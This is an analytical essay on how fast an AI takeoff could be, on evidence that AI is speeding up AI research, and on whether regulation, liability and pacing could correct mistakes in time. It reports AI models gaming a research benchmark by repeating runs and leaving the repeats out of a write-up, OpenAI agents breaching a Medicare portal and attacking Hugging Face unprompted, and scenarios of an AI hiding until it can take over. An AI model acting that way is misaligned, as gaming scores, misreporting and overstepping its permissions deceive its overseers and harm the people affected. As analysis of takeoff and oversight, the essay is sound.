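Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast its total research has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months while total research doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3. Eth and Davidson draw mainly on work by Epoch AI, which estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic problem. These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as new abilities that can't be expressed as efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson's best guess, which allows for these, is that r for AI is between 1 and 4.

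The data are poor. Epoch AI measured research on image recognition by counting the people who published papers about it, which is a rough guide to how much work they did. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the range also includes values below 1, so an explosion is plausible but not a safe prediction.

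*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to turn estimates of this kind into a forecast. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. One reader objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that people would take the formal presentation as evidence that the numbers are reliable. That warning seems fair, but it applies just as much to anyone who is confident that the explosion won't happen.

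Eth and Davidson think r is more likely to still be above 1 if AI takes over the research soon, because r has to fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. If they are right, hurrying makes an explosion more likely, whereas Altman hoped in 2023 that it would make the takeoff slower.

### What could hold the loop back

Researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. The estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a company could have a million AI researchers waiting to test their ideas.

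How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Cotra, in her November post about Anthropic, assumes for simplicity that the two are about equally important, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. A hundred times as much labour then makes discovery ten times as fast. This assumption also makes an explosion harder to get. Doubling the number of AIs produces only about 41% more research, so r has to be above 2, instead of 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 includes values on both sides of 2 as well.

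Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power. If somebody finds a way to train a GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And many AI systems working as researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. These are good replies, but some discoveries may only work in very large models, so small experiments would miss them. Training each new generation can also take months, though more efficient software should shorten that.

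Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If people still have to do half of the work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. If they have to do 5% of it, AI can make the work at most twenty times faster. This limit disappears once AI can do the remaining tasks, so it delays a takeoff more than it slows one.

Learning about the physical world takes time, and intelligence can speed it up only so much. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to wait about five years. Such delays slow a takeoff as Cotra measures it, by progress in physical technology. They slow the passage from AGI to superintelligence much less, because most AI research takes place inside data centers, so AI could become superhuman at nearly all thinking tasks before the drug trial ended.

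### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel long argued that AI's weakness at learning on the job made it much less useful than people expected. He changes his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he would probably have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

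Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that there is still very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs, while AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

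He adds that many advances in AI came from combining existing ideas, which AI is already good at. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies to a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because Jim did and had seen nothing of the kind. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he claims that AI can become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs, and that the research will then make it better at the rest. He expects a single year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between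 GPT-3 and GPT-6. If he is right, Jim's experience at work is a poor guide to how soon the change will come.

Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on X. She argued that progress is easy to automate when there is a score to improve, but much of AI research is finding a score that AI can't cheat on. Patel answers that good scores exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

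Wu also thought he had overlooked the difficulty of getting the right data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel concludes that AI could do this work without being an expert in every subject the data covers.

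A test by Epoch AI gives Wu's objection some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, although they recognized that this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats.

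The models had a score to work toward, but they gamed it, so a human would have had to check everything they did. That removes much of the benefit of automating the work. Two newer models did no better than the human method either, though they appear to have memorized its details, so they apparently had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The result is good evidence that AI could not do all of AI research in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2028.

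### Has AI sped up AI progress yet?

AI companies use AI in their research. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But this figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the company's models improve. An AI could lead all of the work and the models might still improve no faster than before.

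In an interview published in November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

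Even this does not show that each improvement now comes sooner than the last. AI could help a lot and still only keep progress at its old pace as the research gets harder. Better computers helped chip designers in this way. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra explains why this implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. By her square-root rule, that requires four to nine times as much labour. The researchers have also been using up easy ideas faster for several months, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally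 estimate about twelve times. A tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace, as one would expect if experiments were already limiting progress.

The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR decided that AI was the main cause.

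The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and nobody credited that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and it may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this explanation fairly well, because it finds that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the speed-up that remains.

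OpenAI has published more dramatic data on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted its unpublished code after pretraining but before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that their prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

The error measures only part of what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break in the trend. METR hypothesizes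 that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The data also don't show that AI caused the change. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this kind of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the sevenfold figure reflects a company catching up, and the rate should drop once it has caught up. We should know after a few more models whether it does.

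In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that better AI adds much more to research labour than he had expected. The evidence also counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but not against a milder view that computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up must explain why the same research now produces more progress, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. That increase in progress from the same research would itself be a reason to expect a stronger feedback loop. He still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and says it could go either way.

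### What it takes to deny a fast takeoff

Until recently, an accelerationist could deny a fast takeoff by doubting that AI would contribute much to AI research. That doubt is hard to defend in late 2026, so accelerationists who still deny a fast takeoff have to argue that AI's contribution won't lead to one.

Scarce computing power is probably the best argument against a fast takeoff. If it holds progress to five times today's pace, ten years of progress takes two years, and the takeoff is slow. But every new data center weakens that limit. Anyone who counts on scarce computing power to keep change manageable has a reason to worry about Altman's plans to build much more of it, and most accelerationists want those plans to succeed.

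One can also argue that r is already below 1 or soon will be, or that AI software will reach its limits not far above human level. The published estimates are compatible with either view but give little reason to be confident in it. For a takeoff to be slow, progress must also not be too fast when AI takes over the research, because a takeoff can finish within a year even while it is slowing down. Someone who thinks the speed-up of 2026 came mostly from reasoning models and a backlog at OpenAI can reasonably expect a slow start, but they should say what they would expect to see in 2027 if they are wrong.

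One can also consider a fast takeoff unlikely without ruling it out, as Erdil does. He gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is compatible with expecting a slow takeoff but still too high to ignore if an explosion would be dangerous.

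## How slow must change be for mistakes to be corrected?

Change is slow enough if people can put a remedy in place before the problem outgrows it. This depends on the correction time, L, and the time AI capability takes to double, d. While people work on the remedy, capability grows by a factor of 2<sup>L/d</sup>. For example, if the remedy takes a year and capability doubles every six months, the remedy has to work on AI four times as capable as the AI that caused the problem.

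METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which gives a value for d. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on the newest and hardest set. If the trend continues, task length will grow by a factor of about 1.8, to 48 hours, during a three-month delay, and by a factor of about ten, to nearly seven working weeks, during a one-year delay.

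How dangerous an AI is depends on the length of the tasks it can do, but also on what it tries to do, how many copies are running, what they have access to and how well people have protected themselves. An AI that can spend 48 hours on a company's accounts is therefore not 1.8 times as dangerous as one that can manage only 27. Danger can also rise suddenly when task length crosses a threshold. If breaking into a certain hospital takes 30 hours of expert work, the growth from 27 hours to 31 may endanger the hospital more than all the growth from 31 to 270.

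### Some real delays

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Other delays are much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). California's law took effect about a year after it was introduced, and New York's will have taken about 22 months.

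| Delay | Length | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 1.02 times |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| Medicare breach until the government heard of it | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| California's law, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year | 10 times |
| New York's law, from introduction to taking effect | About 22 months | 70 times |

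(The table uses the current doubling time throughout. AI was probably improving more slowly when the two legislatures started work in early 2025.)

The formula can also be used to find how slowly capability must grow for a remedy to arrive in time. Suppose people can cope as long as capability no more than doubles before the remedy is ready. If the remedy takes a year, capability must take at least a year to double, which is more than three times the current doubling time for task length. If people can cope with a fourfold increase, a doubling time of six months is enough. In the twenty-year climb, where capability doubles every twenty months, a law that took as long as New York's would be ready when AI was about twice as capable as when work on the law began. In the one-year climb, a legislature that started on such a law the day AGI arrived would finish ten months after superintelligence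 arrived.

All of this assumes that newer models still have the fault. Developers often fix it in the next version, and then growth in capability does not make that problem worse. The formula also assumes a steady doubling time. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, as in the example where r is 1.2, AI grows about fifteenfold in a year instead of tenfold.

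Only the ratio of L to d matters, so halving L has the same effect as doubling d. If AI grows about tenfold during a one-year delay, either change would cut that growth to about threefold. An accelerationist can therefore try to speed up correction instead of slowing AI down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, lists three things that safe development depends on: learning to build new AI safely, evaluating how risky it is, and restraining development when necessary. The first two mostly shorten L, and only the third lengthens d.

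### Noticing, agreeing, acting and undoing

To correct a mistake, someone has to notice it, and then the people in charge have to agree on a remedy and carry it out. Afterward, they may still have to undo the damage.

Customers quickly notice faults that cost them money, and firms can find others by reading records of what their AI did. Outsiders often have to wait for someone to tell them. In the Medicare case, the Australian government lost about three months before it could start discussing a response, and in November it was still planning one. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A 15-day reporting rule would have saved about two and a half of those months, so it is a simple way to shorten L. But reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't help with faults that nobody has noticed.

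Markets need little agreement to correct a mistake, since each customer can leave without consulting the others and a firm needs only its own managers to decide. Governments usually take much longer, although a shock can speed them up. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety", and the commerce secretary complained that national security had been used to justify regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the same body early access to their models for review. That is a fast reversal for a government, but at the current rate the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown severalfold over that period.

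A firm can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but only its own. Governments are slow to act but can bind every firm, including careless ones. Courts can order a company to stop and force it to hand over documents that customers would never see, but they do most of their work long after the harm. They are also the best of the four at repairing damage that money can repair.

The current move to new encryption involves all of these steps. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that the replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Organisations can hope to switch within months only because it already existed. The US standards agency began looking for such methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If cryptographers had started only after AI found weaknesses in the old encryption, the correction might have taken closer to a decade. Even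 a quick switch won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and can read later if the old encryption fails.

### AI as a tool for defence

Accelerationists can reply that AI will shorten L as well as d. If AI doubles the speed of repairs whenever it doubles the speed of progress, the ratio of L to d stays the same and people are no worse off. Amodei partly agrees, writing that AI will likely be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. As some early evidence of this, Platformer reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed the White House, to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

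This reply is strongest for software, where AI can find a flaw, write a repair and test it, and weaker for steps that depend on people. Suppose a remedy takes a year, half for technical work and half for persuading people to agree and install the result. Infinitely fast AI would remove only the first half, and task length would still grow about 3.2 times in the remaining six months. That is far better than tenfold growth over a full year, and a good reason to build defensive AI quickly, but it doesn't make the delay harmless.

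Outsiders also benefit later. A large software company can use the best AI to fix its products, but a small hospital may have nobody available to install the fix. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Defending against disease is harder still, because even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, testing and manufacturing it would take months, and deaths during that time couldn't be reversed.

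### Reversible errors

Most mistakes are reversible, as accelerationists often point out. A company can correct a wrong invoice or restore a deleted file from a backup. Slow correction makes such mistakes more expensive but rarely permanent, so it would be silly to delay a useful product until it can't make any. Trial and error usually costs less and also teaches developers things they would not have thought to test.

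When the harm is irreversible, correcting a mistake quickly may not help at all. If an AI helps someone release a deadly virus, fixing the model the next morning is too late, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and then finds that it is dangerous can't recall the copies people already have, even if it stops distributing the model.

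A long record of recoverable incidents is only weak evidence that the next one will be recoverable, because AI too weak to do large-scale irreversible damage will produce such a record however careless its developers are. Even an accelerationist who doesn't accept Amodei's forecast of a far worse attack than the one on Hugging Face needs some way to tell when AI has become capable of irreversible harm, preferably before it causes any.

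### The dispute over pacing

In 2026 the disagreement about how to correct mistakes became an argument between Amodei and David Sacks, who trusts competition and the courts to discipline AI companies. In August, Fortune (2026) covered a long post in which Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation after criticism on Sacks's podcast. Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American agency that issues driving licences and is known for slow bureaucracy. Fortune responded that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

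Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to learn much from. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks extra time would be useful.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). They would shorten the correction time, because they could notice problems that a company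 had missed or chosen not to mention. The limits on pace would lengthen the doubling time.

Workers at leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown, according to CBS News (*Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*), and Altman backed the idea of pacing. ABC News reports that OpenAI also committed to outside evaluators, while Meta head Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

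Sacks replied within days. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting a suspension of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm from defective products.

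He repeated the case in interviews. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports his view that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he compares AI with climate change, as a supposedly imminent catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. He says he is open to evidence and would act on a real problem, but not in a "knee-jerk way". Yet he also describes Mythos as at the level of a cyber weapon. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when it arrives before the worst of the harm and people can act on it quickly. He would need to explain why he expects both conditions to hold for a technology he compares to a weapon.

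### What liability can and can't do

Sacks's argument is better than simply trusting customers, as Verdon does, because bystanders can sue too. Liability also doesn't require an official to predict what will go wrong. And it can work without delay, before any court has reached a verdict, because a company that expects to pay for damage in 2029 has a reason to test its model now.

But this works only for damage that the company can foresee and afford. If a company worth $500 billion releases a model that does $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most a quarter of that amount. The rest of the cost falls on outsiders, and the company may not pay even that quarter if the victims are dead or can't prove which AI harmed them. Economists call harms that fall on outsiders externalities, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* argues that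 large technology companies have left such harms out of their accounts for 25 years.

Courts also can't do much once deterrence has failed. A contested liability case can easily take two years, and Sacks warned in May that even three months is an eternity. At the current rate, task length would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

Legislatures can improve liability law, but slowly. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The European Commission proposed the change in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT.

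Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. He writes that obeying new AI rules should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own. Amodei's version is more lenient than Europe's in one respect, because he would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so a company that was careful but unlucky might owe nothing.

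### Slowing down alone

Sacks also said that companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He is partly right, and Anthropic soon did so. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had planned to start in November, and quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

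Amodei announced both in the second part of his essay, at the end of November. He also proposed a law that would make every frontier company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. The law would answer one of the main criticisms of his first plan, which had compared outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, an evaluator can notice a problem but can't make anybody act on it. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

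How much time would these measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from AI Futures Project's model, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

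Postponing one training run by six weeks does much less than a waiting period, which holds up every round of self-improvement. Lifland's model suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers keep working while they wait, so the run starts later but with better methods. Anthropic has therefore shown only that a company can slow down slightly on its own. To slow down more, it would need its rivals to slow down too, which is why Amodei wants a rule that binds them all.

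Two months would help a firm that needs to retrain a faulty model but would do little for a legislature that has yet to draft a bill. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Writing the rules now would shorten the correction time later, even if governments never had to use them, much as the early work on encryption did. An accelerationist could support writing the rules now without agreeing to slow anything down today.

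Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He hopes an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is far too short, and so is any lead the United States has over China.

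## What did the arguments over "foom" leave out?

Accelerationists and safety advocates have often argued as if a takeoff could only last two days or fifty years, usually when debating whether AI will "foom". This leaves out takeoffs of intermediate length, such as two years, in which ninety extra days could matter a great deal. Ninety days would matter much less in a fifty-year takeoff, which leaves plenty of time anyway, and nobody could arrange them in the middle of a two-day takeoff.

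### Six claims in one word

The word spread from an online debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, use it narrowly, for general AIs that improve their own capabilities very quickly. (It seems to be a sound effect. One reader looked it up and found a muffled explosion, and another thought of shaving foam.)

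The debate was about much more than that from the start. *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom* dates Hanson's attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's position to 19 November 2008. In Hanson's summary, an AI rewrites its own code, which makes it better at rewriting its code, and within a few days a single computer goes from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this was a major possibility but only one of several he had in mind. Since then "foom" has come to stand for up to six claims at once, and each can be true without the others:

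| Claim | A future where only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| AI improves itself | AIs at many companies do most AI research for thirty years, but improvements get harder to find and progress stays steady |
| AI becomes superintelligent within days | All companies connect their AIs to more of the world's computers at an ever faster but predictable rate, until capability doubles every few hours |
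| Capability jumps | One published idea takes AI from far below human level to AGI, and then progress stalls |
| One AI or company wins | A company's market share grows slightly every year until, after forty years, it has no rivals |
| AI masters matter | Over a century, obedient AIs gradually learn to build almost anything atom by atom |
| AI disempowers people | Firms and governments hand one decision after another to many different AIs, until people can't take control back |

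The claims support each other. An AI that improves itself is more likely to become superintelligent quickly, and a quick takeoff gives whoever starts first a better chance of winning outright. But refuting one claim doesn't refute the others. Suppose somebody gives the first claim a 70% chance, and gives each later one a 70% chance if all the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then about 12%. The chance that AI disempowers people could be higher, because that could happen without the other five.

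In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) separated some of these parts himself. He thought self-improvement was the most important reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but not the only one. For example, an AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its next planned changes. If it took over all the badly defended computers on the internet, it could speed up enormously without first improving its own design. He also expected a jump when AI first understood AI research as well as human researchers do.

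He was less careful about speed. He argued that once improvements feed back into the AI that makes them, progress should either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would require the difficulty of further improvements to rise at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. In the comments he compared takeoff speeds to temperatures, saying that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and that most possible takeoffs are likewise far too fast or too slow for people to follow.

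A reader named Phil pointed out that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict a takeoff in numbers. If so, he had little basis for saying it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, works for any growth rate m and sets no boundary between fast and slow. These are good objections. Eth and Davidson's model gives takeoffs lasting from under three months to more than 18 years, all of which lie between Yudkowsky's two extremes.

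Somebody replied to Phil that people probably couldn't react within six months either, because an AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. That may be true, but it is a claim about correction time, not about whether AI can improve itself in a day. Testing it would mean finding out how quickly people can detect a hidden AI and what they could then do about it.

### Cannell's case against days or hours

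Jacob Cannell, who has studied AI as an engineer, argues against the strong version of foom in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He defines foom as an AGI going from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours, then dismantling humanity. He thinks this is unlikely, but takes the possibility seriously because people would get only one try at making such an AI safe.

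To improve that much in a few days, an AI would need far more computing power or much better hardware or software. New chips take months or years to make, so the AI would have to use existing ones. Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. He guessed that training a human-level AGI would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and assumed that each further level would take ten times as many.

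If human level takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the next level takes 10<sup>27</sup>, or ten days on every high-end chip in the world. If human level takes only 10<sup>24</sup>, the AI could climb about three levels in a week. But it would first have to get hold of the chips. Renting them all would cost more than $20 million a day, and Cannell thought only about a tenth were for rent. The AI would also need a much better design than anyone else's and a way to train efficiently on chips scattered around the world. Cannell thinks this combination is unlikely.

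Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could get around the shortage of chips with nanotechnology, machines built from individual molecules. Cannell answers that living cells are already about as good as such machines can be, and that a computer made of something similar would take years to learn anything. He also doubts that much better software remains to be found, because over hundreds of millions of years evolution repeatedly produced similar designs, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He compares this to video games, where programmers soon reached the limits of each new console, and no improvement in code would let a 1970s Atari run a modern game engine.

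His point about software is the least convincing. Eth and Davidson's comparison with the brain implies that software could improve a hundredfold before AI even learns as efficiently as people do. His hardware figures are also out of date. If the world's stock of AI chips had grown as fast as OpenAI's, which multiplied by about 2.2 each year, it would now be about 16 times as large, and the ten-day run would take about 15 hours.

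Cannell may still be right that a takeoff won't happen in hours or days, but his argument does little to rule out one that takes months. Even on his 2023 figures, an AI that controlled all the chips could climb two levels above human in about 110 days if human level took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and four levels if it took 10<sup>24</sup>. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, and few legislatures could pass a law before it ended.

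### Sacks and the leapfrogging models

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post and endorsed it in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). According to Sacks, the doomers had assumed a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models were scoring about the same on tests and specialising in different things. He added that companies kept overtaking each other, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".

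Close competition is good evidence that no one company or model had already pulled away. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* described the post's main point as being that fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched. Close competition also counts against the scenario in Hanson's summary, in which a single computer does everything. But Sacks also drew a conclusion about speed, and close competition is weak evidence for that.

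Suppose five companies each double the capability of their best model every month, and each releases a new model in a different week. They would overtake each other constantly, and within a year their models would be about 4,000 times as capable. If they doubled capability only every twenty months, they could overtake each other just as often. Frequent overtaking shows that the companies are improving at similar rates, but it is almost no evidence of how fast they are improving.

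A close race may not stay close, either. As progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability:

| Time capability takes to double | Advantage from a one-month lead |
|---|---|
| 20 months | 4% |
| 3.6 months | 21% |
| 1 month | 2 times as capable |
| 1 week | About 20 times as capable |

In the late explosion, the whole takeoff lasts a week, so a company that was a month behind would miss it altogether. (Its spies might not. A rival who steals the leader's methods can catch up in an afternoon.)

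In August 2025, Sacks was also looking for the effects of self-improvement before much of it had happened, since Claude was still leading hardly any of Anthropic's research six months later. Someone who expected a fast takeoff after AI took over the research could therefore have expected the same close competition at that point. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that sudden takeoffs in general would come with little warning.

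The post should still have made people slightly less confident in a fast takeoff, but it hardly refutes the doomers. Suppose someone gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and thought the chance of such close competition in August 2025 was 70% if a fast takeoff was coming and 90% if it wasn't. After seeing the competition, they should lower their 30% to 25%.

Sacks did add that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He also called AGI overhyped, so in August 2025 he was not someone who expected AGI soon while denying a fast takeoff. He expected AI to remain a set of useful tools that people have to prompt and check. Cowen was very pleased with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, but saw it as evidence against both the destructive and the utopian scenarios. Both men avoided the tension by expecting less from AI.

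Later evidence has fit Sacks's picture less well. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but less than a year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. By May 2026 he was warning that three months was an eternity in frontier AI. The field also sped up without any one company winning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November Paul Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results produced in about a month by the systems of two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

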